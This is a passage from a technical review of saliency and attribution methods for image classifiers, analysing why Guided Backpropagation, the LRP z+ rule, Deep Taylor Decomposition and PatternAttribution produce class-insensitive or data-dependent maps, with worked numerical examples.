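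Their common element is the negative filtering rule. In the gradient's backward pass, layer $l$ turns the signal $r_l$ into $W_l^\top M_l\, r_l$. A filtering rule $F_l$ first sets some entries of the weights or the mask to zero. It is a negative filtering rule if, whenever it removes something,

$$\langle h_{l-1},\, F_l(W_l^\top M_l)\, r_l\rangle \;>\; \langle h_{l-1},\, W_l^\top M_l\, r_l\rangle ,$$

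where $h_{l-1}$ holds the activations of the layer below. The filtered signal must have a larger inner product with these activations than the unfiltered one.

The inner product of $h_{l-1}$ with the weight vector of an active neuron $k$ is the neuron's activation $a_k$, so the neuron adds $a_k r_k$ to the right-hand side. Guided Backpropagation removes the neurons with negative $r_k$, and therefore only negative terms. The z+ rule removes negative weights, which also contribute only negative terms because relevance and activations are non-negative. The same argument applies to Deep Taylor Decomposition, except at the pixels, where it uses a separate rule.

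The fit is looser for the other cases than Zheng and colleagues suggest. RectGrad's threshold is normally positive, so it removes small positive terms as well. If three neurons contribute 5, 1 and 1 and only the first passes the threshold, the inner product falls from 7 to 5. The z+ rule also multiplies each neuron's signal by a factor equal to its activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. This factor is 0.1 for a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9, and 1 for a neuron with a single positive contribution. Zheng and colleagues write it as one constant for the layer and drop it, because maps are rescaled before display. Rescaling cancels a constant, but factors that differ between neurons can change the shape of the map.

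Their first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer. If the weights are random with mean zero and have no preferred direction, and there are enough filters, then any negative filtering rule gives $R(x) \approx x$ after rescaling both to the same length. Normally distributed weights satisfy this condition, so Nie and colleagues' result for Guided Backpropagation is a special case. The condition on the weights is essential because a larger inner product does not guarantee a larger cosine. For the input (1, 0), changing a map from (1, 0) to (2, 5) doubles the inner product but lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.37. When the weights have no preferred direction, the components perpendicular to the input cancel, which prevents this.

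The result also depends on the weights having zero mean. If all the weights were positive and the image had no negative values, every filter would be active and the average weight vector would be the same at every pixel. Guided Backpropagation would then return a uniform grey instead of the image.

### How alignment passes from layer to layer

Zheng and colleagues' second theorem covers deeper networks. The weight vectors of a layer's active neurons tend to align with the activations of the layer below, so a filtered signal passing through them comes to resemble those activations. This repeats at each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels and resembles the image. Randomizing the weights of an upper layer doesn't prevent this, because the weight vectors of active neurons in a random layer also tend to align with their input.

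If the signal at a layer is already proportional to its activations $h_l$, the next step down computes $W_l^\top h_l$, which in effect runs the layer in reverse. In *Why are deep nets reversible*, Arora, Liang and Ma (2015) studied such reverse passes for dense networks whose weights behave like random numbers, and tested this assumption on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They proved, for up to three layers, that an input generated in reverse produces roughly the original hidden activations when passed forward through the network. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the original image, since many inputs can share the same hidden activations. But it relies on the same cancellation, and their experiments suggest that some of the random-weight theory carries over to trained dense layers.

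Nie and colleagues had instead approximated the signal that arrives at the first layer as zero-mean noise, so in their account all the recovery happens in that layer. They reached this approximation by neglecting the effect of any single weight on whether its neuron is active. That effect is tiny for one weight, but it adds up over thousands of neurons and makes the first layer recover the image. Their conclusion for Guided Backpropagation still holds, because alignment from the upper layers can only help, but Zheng and colleagues' cascade describes those layers better.

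For the z+ rule, the cascade is simpler still. In a wide layer with random weights, each lower neuron $j$ receives the average of many shares, and the weights average out. What remains is approximately

$$R_j \approx \frac{a_j}{\sum_i a_i} \sum_k R_k .$$

The upper neurons matter only through their total relevance (rank-1 collapse), and the lower neurons share this total in proportion to their activations (alignment). For random weights, at least, the two accounts describe the same approximation.

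Most of the alignment here comes from the factor $a_j$, which is part of the z+ rule. Zheng and colleagues found that maps from random networks still resemble the image without the final multiplication by the input. The selection of active neurons can explain this, because with normally distributed weights, the average positive weight from input $j$ to an active neuron is proportional to $1 + a_j/\|a\|$. The second term is small, about 3% for 1,000 equally active inputs, but rescaling a map for display removes the constant and leaves the part proportional to $a_j$.

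### Tests on VGG-16

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 with random weights from a normal, a ring-shaped and a uniform distribution, and the results support it. This is expected for zero-mean weights, because a neuron sums many independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of the individual weights, so the exact shape of that distribution should matter little.

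Another test compared the top 10% of activations with the bottom 10%. It addressed Binder and colleagues' argument that maps stay similar because large activations keep dominating after randomization. If that were the main cause, the smallest activations should preserve much less of the map. Zheng and colleagues report that alignment predicted the outcome better. This makes sense in a deep network, because every lower layer pulls the signal towards its own activations again, even if the signal started from weakly active neurons. But the test does little to distinguish alignment from rank-1 collapse. If the neurons are selected in one upper layer, a collapsed product of z+ matrices will also return the same map for either group.

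To distinguish this account from rank-1 collapse, Zheng and colleagues removed weights instead of randomizing them, and this time the maps changed. In their account, the map is a sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and removing some leaves gaps in the circle, so the parts perpendicular to the input no longer cancel. They argue that rank-1 collapse would leave the maps unchanged.

### Does the removal test refute rank-1 collapse?

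The rank-1 theorem makes no such prediction. Under the theorem, every class gets the same map $c$, but $c$ depends on the propagation matrices, and removing weights changes those. The matrix from the earlier two-neuron example shows two ways in which this can happen:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

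The original matrix gives the map (0.57, 0.43) from any starting point. Removing the weight between the second upper neuron and the first lower one gives the second matrix. Its powers still collapse, but more slowly, and the map becomes (0, 1). Removing the other cross-connection as well gives the identity matrix, which passes the starting relevance to the bottom unchanged. Its columns are orthogonal, a case that Sixt and colleagues explicitly exclude. Neither change in the map contradicts the theorem.

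In a wide dense layer, removing a moderate share of the weights should mainly change the direction $c$. Stopping the collapse would require removing a large share, because the collapse was still quick in Sixt and colleagues' simulations when half of the matrix entries were set to zero.

The removal test refutes a stronger reading, in which a collapsed map does not depend on the weights at all. If removing weights only in the upper layers had a large effect, that would also count against the claim that the lower layers alone fix the shape of a z+ map, since the matrices below would be unchanged. The theorem would still hold, but the product of the lower matrices would not be close enough to rank 1, perhaps because the removal had moved relevance between image positions that the convolutions mix slowly. Measuring cosine similarity convergence on the network after removal would settle whether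 the product is close enough to rank 1.

The two accounts also make different assumptions about the network's weights. Rank-1 collapse follows for both trained and random weights if the columns overlap enough, and it directly implies class insensitivity. Alignment covers more methods and predicts what the map looks like, but its theorems assume random weights. For trained networks, its support comes from experiments and the looser argument about dead zones.

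Nie and colleagues regard image recovery as essentially unrelated to the network's decision, while Zheng and colleagues think the maps show the input information that the network uses to decide. For Guided Backpropagation, the experiment with partly trained networks supports a view between these two. If a patch vanishes from the map, it probably failed to get through the convolutional layers, so the map reflects something about the trained network. A patch that remains was available to the dense layers, but the map would look much the same if those layers ignored it.

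## Deep Taylor Decomposition and the choice of root points

Rank-1 collapse and input alignment describe what the z+ rule does to relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) was meant to show that the z+ rule is the right one. If the derivation held, there would be some reason to doubt the tests rather than the saliency maps. People do rely on the derivation. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues that calls LRP trustworthy because of its theoretical underpinning.

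### From one expansion to many

Let $f$ be a function that is positive when an image contains a certain object and zero when it doesn't. A root point $\tilde x$ is an input with $f(\tilde x) = 0$. For a picture of a building, it might be the same picture with the building blurred. The first-order Taylor expansion around it is

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon .$$

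The first term is zero, and $\varepsilon$ collects the higher-order terms. Each term of the sum belongs to one pixel, so it can serve as that pixel's relevance. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the relevances add up to the output.

This works badly for a whole deep network. Montavon and colleagues note that searching for the nearest root is slow and may fail, and that the root often looks just like the original image, so the difference $x - \tilde x$ shows nothing useful. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe an easy alternative in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a ReLU network without biases, a darkened copy $\delta x$ of the image lies in the same linear region as $x$ for any positive $\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, so does the output, and the relevance becomes gradient × input. They reject this choice because an almost black image is too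 far from $x$ to put the prediction in context, which they say leads to spurious negative scores.

DTD instead expands each neuron separately. It treats the relevance $R_k$ of an upper neuron as a function of the activations $a_j$ below, gives that neuron its own root point $\tilde a^{(k)}$, and adds up what each lower neuron receives:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{\tilde a^{(k)}} \big(a_j - \tilde a_j^{(k)}\big).$$

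The same step then repeats one layer further down, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

In the simplest case, the output is the sum of one layer of ReLU neurons. Such a sum is zero only if every neuron is zero, so the root for the top step is the zero vector, and each neuron receives relevance equal to its activation. The next step has to expand $R_k = [w_k \cdot a + b_k]^+$, where $w_k$ is the neuron's weight vector. One starts at the actual input $a$ and moves along a chosen direction $v$ until the neuron reaches zero, which happens at

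$$\tilde a = a - \frac{w_k \cdot a + b_k}{w_k \cdot v}\, v .$$

Inserting this root into the expansion gives a propagation rule with the fractions

$$P_{jk} = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}} .$$

These fractions sum to 1 for every direction that leads to a root. The direction is the only free choice, and it determines the rule.

### Four rules from one neuron

The neuron in the earlier example has weights (1, −1), input (2, 1) and output 1. The nearest root lies along the weight vector, $v = (1, -1)$. Since $w \cdot v = 2$, subtracting half of $v$ from the input brings the output to zero, which puts the root at (1.5, 1.5). The input minus the root is (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying each component by its weight gives the relevance (0.5, 0.5). This is the w² rule, so called because it distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

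The z+ rule changes only the inputs with positive weights, so $v = (2, 0)$ and the root is (1, 1). LRP-γ changes all inputs in proportion to their values, but multiplies the change by $1 + \gamma$ for those with positive weights. LRP-0 moves the input in a straight line towards the origin.

| Rule | Direction | Root point | Distance from input | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² rule | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) |
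| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) | 1.37 | (4/3, −1/3) |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, −1) |

Each row is an exact Taylor expansion whose relevance scores sum to 1. The neuron is zero wherever its two inputs are equal, so every point $(s, s)$ is a root, and expanding around it gives the relevance $(2 - s,\; s - 1)$. Varying $s$ produces every pair of scores that sums to 1. DTD requires non-negative scores, which restricts $s$ to the range from 1 to 2 but still allows everything from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

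### Why the input domain does not settle the choice

Montavon and colleagues wanted to choose the rule based on the input domain, the set of values a layer can receive. If every real number is allowed, they take the nearest root, which gives the w² rule. Inputs that come from a ReLU layer can't be negative, but the nearest root can have negative entries. For example, with weights (1, 3) and input (2, 0.1), the nearest root is (1.77, −0.59). For ReLU outputs they therefore search only the segment between the input and a copy of it in which every entry with a positive weight is set to zero. The copy has no positive contributions left, so the neuron must reach zero somewhere on the segment. The root found there gives the z+ rule.

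For pixels, which have a smallest value $l$ and a largest value $h$, the search starts from the image that suppresses the neuron most, in which pixels with positive weights are at $l$ and those with negative weights are at $h$. This gives the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule. In the example with $l = 0$, the rule gives (2/3, 1/3) if $h = 2$ and (1/3, 2/3) if $h = 5$. The larger share of relevance moves from the first input to the second, although the neuron and its input values are the same.

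The domain can rule out some roots, but it doesn't determine a unique one. All four roots in the table are non-negative, so all four are possible ReLU outputs. The w² root is also closer to the input than the z+ root, so choosing the nearest admissible root would not give the z+ rule here. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a segment to make it feasible, but did not argue that the root on this segment is better. They also note in their supplement that the segment used for LRP-0 lies inside all three domains. The domain therefore gives no basis for choosing between the z+ rule and LRP-0, although the two behave very differently when the upper layers change.

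### The constant factor in deep networks

In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden neuron is no longer equal to its activation. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, objected that DTD assumes this equality at every layer although it holds only at the last one. The version for deep networks needs something weaker, that relevance is proportional to activation. If the layer above uses the z+ rule, the relevance of neuron $k$ is

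$$R_k = a_k\, d_k, \qquad d_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_i a_i w_{il}^+},$$

where $l$ runs over the neurons of the layer above. The training-free approximation treats $d_k$ as a positive constant. Then $R_k$ is just a rescaled copy of the neuron, with the same roots, and the constant cancels from the fractions. The rules for a single layer thus apply to every layer, without any search for roots or extra training.

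Montavon and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that $a_k$ appears directly in $d_k$ only as one term in a sum over many neurons, so its effect should be small. With pooling, the formula has another factor, which they also treat as constant. Their argument is reasonable if only one neuron changes, but moving the lower activations to a root point changes the whole layer and the relevances $R_l$ that come from above.

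The two-pixel network from the first section, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the output $h_1 - h_2$, shows what the approximation can cost. For the input (2, 1), the z+ rule gives the whole relevance of 2 to $h_1$. As a function of the pixels, this relevance is

$$R_{h_1} = h_1 - h_2 = x_1 .$$

An exact expansion around a root with $x_1 = 0$ correctly assigns the pixels relevances of (2, 0). The training-free approximation sets $R_{h_1} = d \cdot (x_1 + x_2)$ with $d = 2/3$ held constant, and gives (1.33, 0.67). The true factor is $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$, which rises to 1 as the second pixel goes to zero. The second pixel's effect on $h_2$ exactly cancels its effect on $h_1$, and holding $d$ constant discards this cancellation. This error occurs within a single linear region, so smaller steps to the root would not help.

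For LRP-0, the factor is the gradient $\partial f/\partial a_k$, which is constant within a linear region but can be negative. Montavon and colleagues wanted positive factors, which the z+ rule guarantees, but it does not guarantee that they are constant.

Gu and colleagues proved that, under DTD's own assumption about relevance, including all higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion leads to the same rules, so omitting those terms does not cause the problem. This makes sense because an active ReLU neuron is exactly linear. They also found that maps for different classes were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and attributed this to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same for every class. This can't be the whole explanation, since LRP-0 uses the same pattern and its maps do change with the class.

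Montavon and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need the constant factor. It trains a small extra network to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below and the relevance above, then decomposes the prediction. They compared the two versions on pairs of handwritten digits, where a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. The maps were of similar quality, which they took as a sign that the approximation is valid in practice. This is weak evidence for deep classifiers, because the network had only two layers of ReLU neurons. It also had a single output, so there was no other class to explain and class insensitivity could not have shown up.

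### Where a root point may lie

A first-order expansion of a ReLU function is exact only if the gradient stays the same between the root and the input. If the root lies in another linear region, its gradient may have little to do with the gradient at the input, and the error has no bound. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't relax this condition, because the region in which a layer's relevance function is linear can never be larger than the corresponding linear region of the network above. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with depth, so they may be tiny. Valid roots may therefore have to be indistinguishable from the input, which DTD was supposed to avoid.

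Negative biases create a related problem. Montavon and colleagues require all biases to be zero or negative, so that the output is zero at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf reply that with a bias of −1 the neuron is inactive at the origin and its gradient there is zero, so the origin lies in the wrong region. This objection applies to the origin but not to the rule that searches along the line towards it. If the example neuron has a bias of −0.5, it outputs 0.5, and its output reaches zero halfway to the origin, at (1, 0.5). Using the gradient from the active side gives the relevance (1, −0.5), which sums to the output of 0.5.

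To check where the rules' root points lie, Sixt and Landgraf built a random network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons, with biases of zero or below. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root points. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the test can miss roots that lie in the wrong region. None of the four rules (LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z+) had matching gradients for all roots, as required. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.70% of the roots. For 13.85%, the network's output at the root was the same as at the original input, so the step to the root could not explain the output.

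One counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, and it can come from an untrained network as well as a trained one. But the percentages don't measure how large the errors in the maps are, partly because a root can lie outside the network's linear region while the expansion of its neuron remains exact. Suppose the output is the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2)$, and the input is (2, 1). At (1, 1), the z+ root of the first neuron, the second neuron is inactive and the network's gradient is different. The expansion of the first neuron is still exact, because its relevance doesn't depend on the second. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance normally does depend on other neurons, so leaving the region usually matters.

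The other reason is that the step length in Sixt and Landgraf's pseudocode for the test depends on the neuron's relevance instead of its activation, while the weights stay unscaled. If the example neuron had a relevance of 0.5, the γ = 1 step would end at (1.33, 0.83), where the neuron still outputs 0.5. Some of the points tested below the top layer are therefore not roots of their neurons.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

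Even if every root is valid, the result depends on whether the roots move when the input changes. Sixt and Landgraf first consider roots that stay the same for all inputs in a small neighbourhood. Picking one root per linear region would be an example, and an efficient one, since each region would need only one search. In this case all the layer-by-layer expansions collapse into

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f_c(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

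where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a root at zero and $R(0) = 0$, this is gradient × input. DTD was meant to be more stable than the gradient, but with fixed roots it returns the gradient in another form.

Suppose the hidden root in the two-pixel network is fixed at (1, 1). The hidden relevances are then $h_1 - 1$ and $1 - h_2$, with gradients (1, 1) and (0, −1) with respect to the pixels. Expanding both around a black image gives (2, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to (2, 0), the same as gradient × input. The formula applies only when all the hidden neurons share one pixel root. If each neuron has its own, as DTD allows, the terms no longer simplify in this way.

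Most rules used in practice have roots that move with the input. The z+ root in the hidden layer of this network is $(h_2, h_2)$, for example. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of hidden activations with weights $w_k$, and that $\tilde h(h)$ is the root chosen for $h$. The relevance of neuron $k$ is $w_k\,(h_k - \tilde h_k(h))$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial h_i} = w_k\left(\delta_{ki} - \frac{\partial \tilde h_k}{\partial h_i}\right),$$

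where $\delta_{ki}$ is 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. The next expansion down uses this derivative. Its last term describes how the root moves, which DTD leaves to the user. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

A concrete construction for the two-pixel network bears this out. Choose the hidden root $(2h_2, 2h_2)$, which is (2, 2) for the given input. It is non-negative, and the output there is zero. The hidden relevances are

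$$R_{h_1} = h_1 - 2h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad R_{h_2} = h_2 = x_2,$$

and both equal 1. Every point $(s, s)$ is a root of the first, which therefore gives the pixels $(2 - s,\; s - 1)$. The second is zero where $x_2$ is zero and gives (0, 1). Together the pixels receive

$$(2 - s,\; s).$$

Setting $s = 2/3$ gives the same relevances as the z+ rule, while $s = 2$ assigns all the relevance to the pixel that has no influence on the output. Every root here lies in the correct linear region or on its edge, and every expansion is exact, so the validity condition doesn't exclude any of these results.

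The general proof has a gap for the z+ rule. It drops second derivatives because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the relevance function need not be. For a neuron with weights (1, 1, −1), the z+ rule assigns the first input the relevance $a_1(a_1 + a_2 - a_3)/(a_1 + a_2)$, which is not linear in the activations. The proof's formula for moving roots is therefore exact only if the roots move linearly, as in the construction above. The objection to the theory still holds, because one such family of roots is enough to make the answer arbitrary.

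Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as the softplus, $\ln(1 + e^t)$, would remove the boundaries between linear regions, so the expansion could use any point. But each expansion differentiates a relevance function that already contains derivatives. Sixt and Landgraf show that if the roots depend on the input, a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$, whose behaviour nobody has worked out. Fixed roots would avoid this, because the derivative at a fixed point is a constant, but the first-order expansion would no longer be exact. A softplus also never reaches zero, so a single softplus neuron has no exact root.

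### How much freedom the standard rules leave

The z+ rule produces one map for a given network and image, and the user can't change it by choosing different root points. The original training-free method leaves very little to choose. Its formula for $d_k$ assumes the z+ rule in the layer above, so Montavon and colleagues prescribe that rule for every layer except the lowest, where the w² or $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule may replace it. "Any explanation" therefore overstates what this method can output, though it describes the theory accurately, because the calculation that supports the z+ rule would support competing rules just as well.

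Later practice mixes rules across layers, which gives users more freedom. With four rules to choose from in each of VGG-16's 16 layers, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Nobody would think to try most of them, and many would give similar maps. But a user can try several and keep the one whose map looks best, and DTD provides no criterion for rejecting that choice.

The lack of a criterion for choosing root points does not by itself cause class insensitivity. Rank-1 collapse follows from the propagation matrices, regardless of the theory used to derive the rule. DTD contributed to the insensitivity by requiring non-negative relevance and then treating the factor that carries information from the upper layers as constant.

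### Judging the rules by their results

LRP's developers have never justified the method by the derivation alone. Samek and colleagues write that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, and they decline to propose one. They say LRP can be embedded in DTD, but that the backward pass has to be designed carefully for each type of layer. The overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* likewise bases the choice of rules on whether they give good explanations. According to Sixt and Landgraf, it advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

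This is a defensible way to develop a tool, and many useful methods worked well before they had a good theory. But the rules then need evidence of their own, and some of the early evidence can now be read differently. In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues found that DTD maps looked similar across models and datasets, whereas the best LRP settings varied. With α = 2 and β = 1, LRP did well on one ImageNet network, gave overly sparse maps on another, and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. They counted DTD's uniformity as an advantage, but maps that depend mainly on the image and the lower layers would also look similar for different networks.

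Understandability is a poor substitute for a correctness criterion, because a clear map can be wrong. Samek and colleagues themselves say that an explanation must highlight the features "actually used by the model, otherwise it is useless". They also want negative scores for features that count against the prediction, such as trees in a photograph classified as urban. DTD does not allow negative scores, so by this later standard the z+ rule fails even for the single neuron with weights (1, −1).

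Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair DTD. They contrast it with the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages a feature's effect on the output over all orders in which features could be added. The Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies a set of four axioms, and DTD has no comparable result.

### Expanding the whole network instead

A Taylor expansion can also be a means of comparing methods. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the whole network around one baseline input and keep the higher-order terms. Since a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, they use softplus networks as a stand-in. Terms that contain only one feature make up its independent effect, and terms that contain several features make up their interaction effects. Each of the fourteen methods, which include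 LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor and DeepLIFT, then amounts to a way of allocating these effects:

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_S w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $\psi(j)$ is the independent effect of feature $j$, and $J(S)$ is the interaction effect of the features in the set $S$. The methods differ only in the weights $w$.

Their example is a classifier for study rooms with the output $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 plus a third of the interaction, 3.67 in total, and gives the desk and the lamp 0.67 each. Removing one object at a time and recording the drop in output gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp. These scores add up to 9 because the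 method counts the interaction three times.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each feature's independent effect entirely to that feature, assign interaction effects only to the features involved, and distribute each interaction effect completely. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three principles. The z+ rule violates the first principle in the two-pixel network because it assigns part of the first pixel's independent effect to the second pixel.

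These principles exclude some answers that DTD permits, but they don't determine a unique one. Giving the whole interaction effect in the study room to the lamp would also satisfy them. The baseline is also a free choice, much like the root point in DTD. If the baseline for the two-pixel network is a grey image with values (1, 1) instead of a black one, the first pixel's independent effect falls from 2 to 1.

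## How noise and offsets in the input data mislead attributions

Deep Taylor Decomposition leaves the choice of root point open because a neuron's weights do not determine one, but the training data can help to choose it. Two neurons with the same weights may serve quite different purposes if their inputs come from different sources, and a method that uses only the weights and a single input can't distinguish between these purposes.

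### A network that subtracts noise

Suppose that one sensor measures a quantity $y$ but also picks up noise $\varepsilon$, while another sensor picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = \varepsilon .$$

A linear neuron with weights (1, −1) recovers $y$ exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = y$. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to separate two parts of the input. The signal, here $(y, 0)$, varies with the target, while the distractor, here $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, does not. The model needs $x_2$ to cancel the distractor, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$.

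With $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the input is (2, 1), and this is the neuron from the earlier examples. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both sensors look equally important. LRP-0 gives (2, −1). If the noise rises to 3, the input becomes (4, 3) and the LRP-0 scores become (4, −3), although $y$ and the output are still 1. In general, the scores are $(y + \varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$. The noise cancels in the neuron's sum but remains in the individual scores. Kindermans and colleagues blame this for the noisy look of LRP-0 maps.

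The w² rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which assigns half the output to the noise sensor. The z+ rule gives (1, 0), which seems right but depends on how the noise is recorded. If the second sensor reports $5 - \varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, the neuron needs weights (1, 1) and a bias of −5, and the input becomes (2, 4). With the bias left out of the denominator, the z+ rule now gives (0.33, 0.67), so two thirds of the relevance go to the sensor whose reading doesn't depend on $y$.

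In this example, the direction of the weight vector depends entirely on the distractor, so we can learn little from the weights about where the signal is. If the second sensor picked up the noise twice as strongly, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although $y$ would still appear only in $x_1$. If the first sensor measured $2y + \varepsilon$, the weights would shrink to (0.5, −0.5), but their direction would stay the same.

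### Estimating the signal from the data

To find the signal, one needs to know how the inputs vary together. Let $f = w^\top x$ be the neuron's output before any ReLU, and suppose that the signal is $a f$ for some fixed vector $a$, called the pattern. The remainder $x - a f$ should then contain only the distractor and have no correlation with the output:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x - a f,\, f] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, f]}{\mathrm{var}[f]} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w} .$$

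If $y$ has variance $\sigma_y^2$ and the independent noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the example gives

$$\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 + \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The pattern points along the first sensor's axis, however strong the noise is. Multiplying it by the weights and the output gives the scores $(y, 0)$. In Deep Taylor Decomposition, every point $(s, s)$ is a root of this neuron, and the data determine which one to use. For this input, the root point is $x - a f = (2,1) - (1,0) = (1,1)$, which equals the noise.

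The same neuron gets different scores if the data are different. Let $x_1$ be a shop's income and $x_2$ its costs, uncorrelated and with equal variance, and let the target be the profit. The weights are still (1, −1), but now both features are informative. The pattern is (0.5, −0.5), and for the input (2, 1) the scores are (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that, in linear models generally, weights that cancel noise in correlated features would combine separate pieces of evidence if the features were independent.

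The idea comes from brain imaging, where Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a linear model can have large weights at places unrelated to the target. In their 2016 paper on noise and distractors, Kindermans and colleagues applied this idea to propagation rules by asking which data each rule suits. LRP-0 suits data with no distractor, because it treats the whole input as signal, while the w² rule suits data in which the signal lies along the weight vector. On handwritten digits with added noise, the LRP-0 maps were crisp at first and got worse as the noise increased, while the maps from a learned pattern degraded much less. Kindermans and colleagues thought LRP-0 was safer in the upper layers, where earlier work had found less noise.

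### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A deep network needs a pattern for every neuron. A neuron with a ReLU only has to cancel the distractor on inputs that activate it, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate its pattern from those inputs. With $\mathbb{E}_+$ for the average over inputs where $f > 0$, the pattern is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x f] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_+[x f] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[f]\big)} .$$

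PatternNet runs the backward pass of the gradient with $a_+$ in place of each weight vector to estimate the signal in the image. PatternAttribution uses the elementwise product $w \odot a_+$ instead, to measure how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. It is a form of Deep Taylor Decomposition with root points learned from data.

They tested the patterns on VGG-16, computing them from half of the ImageNet training images in three to four hours on four GPUs. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and checked how well a linear regression could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. A good estimate should leave little to predict. The weight vectors did reasonably well in the first layer but were hardly better than random directions in the higher layers. The learned patterns removed much more of the information, and the ReLU version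 was clearly better than the simple linear one in the dense layers.

An occlusion test replaced 9 × 9 patches with their mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, when PatternAttribution ranked the patches. But the simple linear pattern did worse than LRP-0, even though it had matched the ReLU version in nearly all the convolutional layers. Good estimates for single neurons therefore don't guarantee a good map for the whole network.

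### Patterns can collapse as well

The pattern is computed by multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Sixt and colleagues noticed that this is one step of power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Even one multiplication can pull different vectors together. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 10 and 1, neurons with the perpendicular weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have patterns that point along (10, 1) and (10, −1), only about 11 degrees apart.

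VGG-16 shows the same tendency. In almost all layers, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the next one. If the leading directions of five such layers lined up perfectly, the ratio for their product would exceed 7,000. In the CSC measurements, PatternNet was among the methods that converged fastest. Sixt and colleagues remark that this might be desirable, since PatternNet is supposed to find the signal direction. A single direction would make sense for a network that detects one thing, but VGG-16 distinguishes 1,000 classes, whose signals should differ.

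PatternAttribution is harder to analyse because of the elementwise multiplication by the weights. For uncorrelated inputs with variances $\sigma_j^2$, the simple linear pattern gives the fractions

$$w_j a_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2 w_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2},$$

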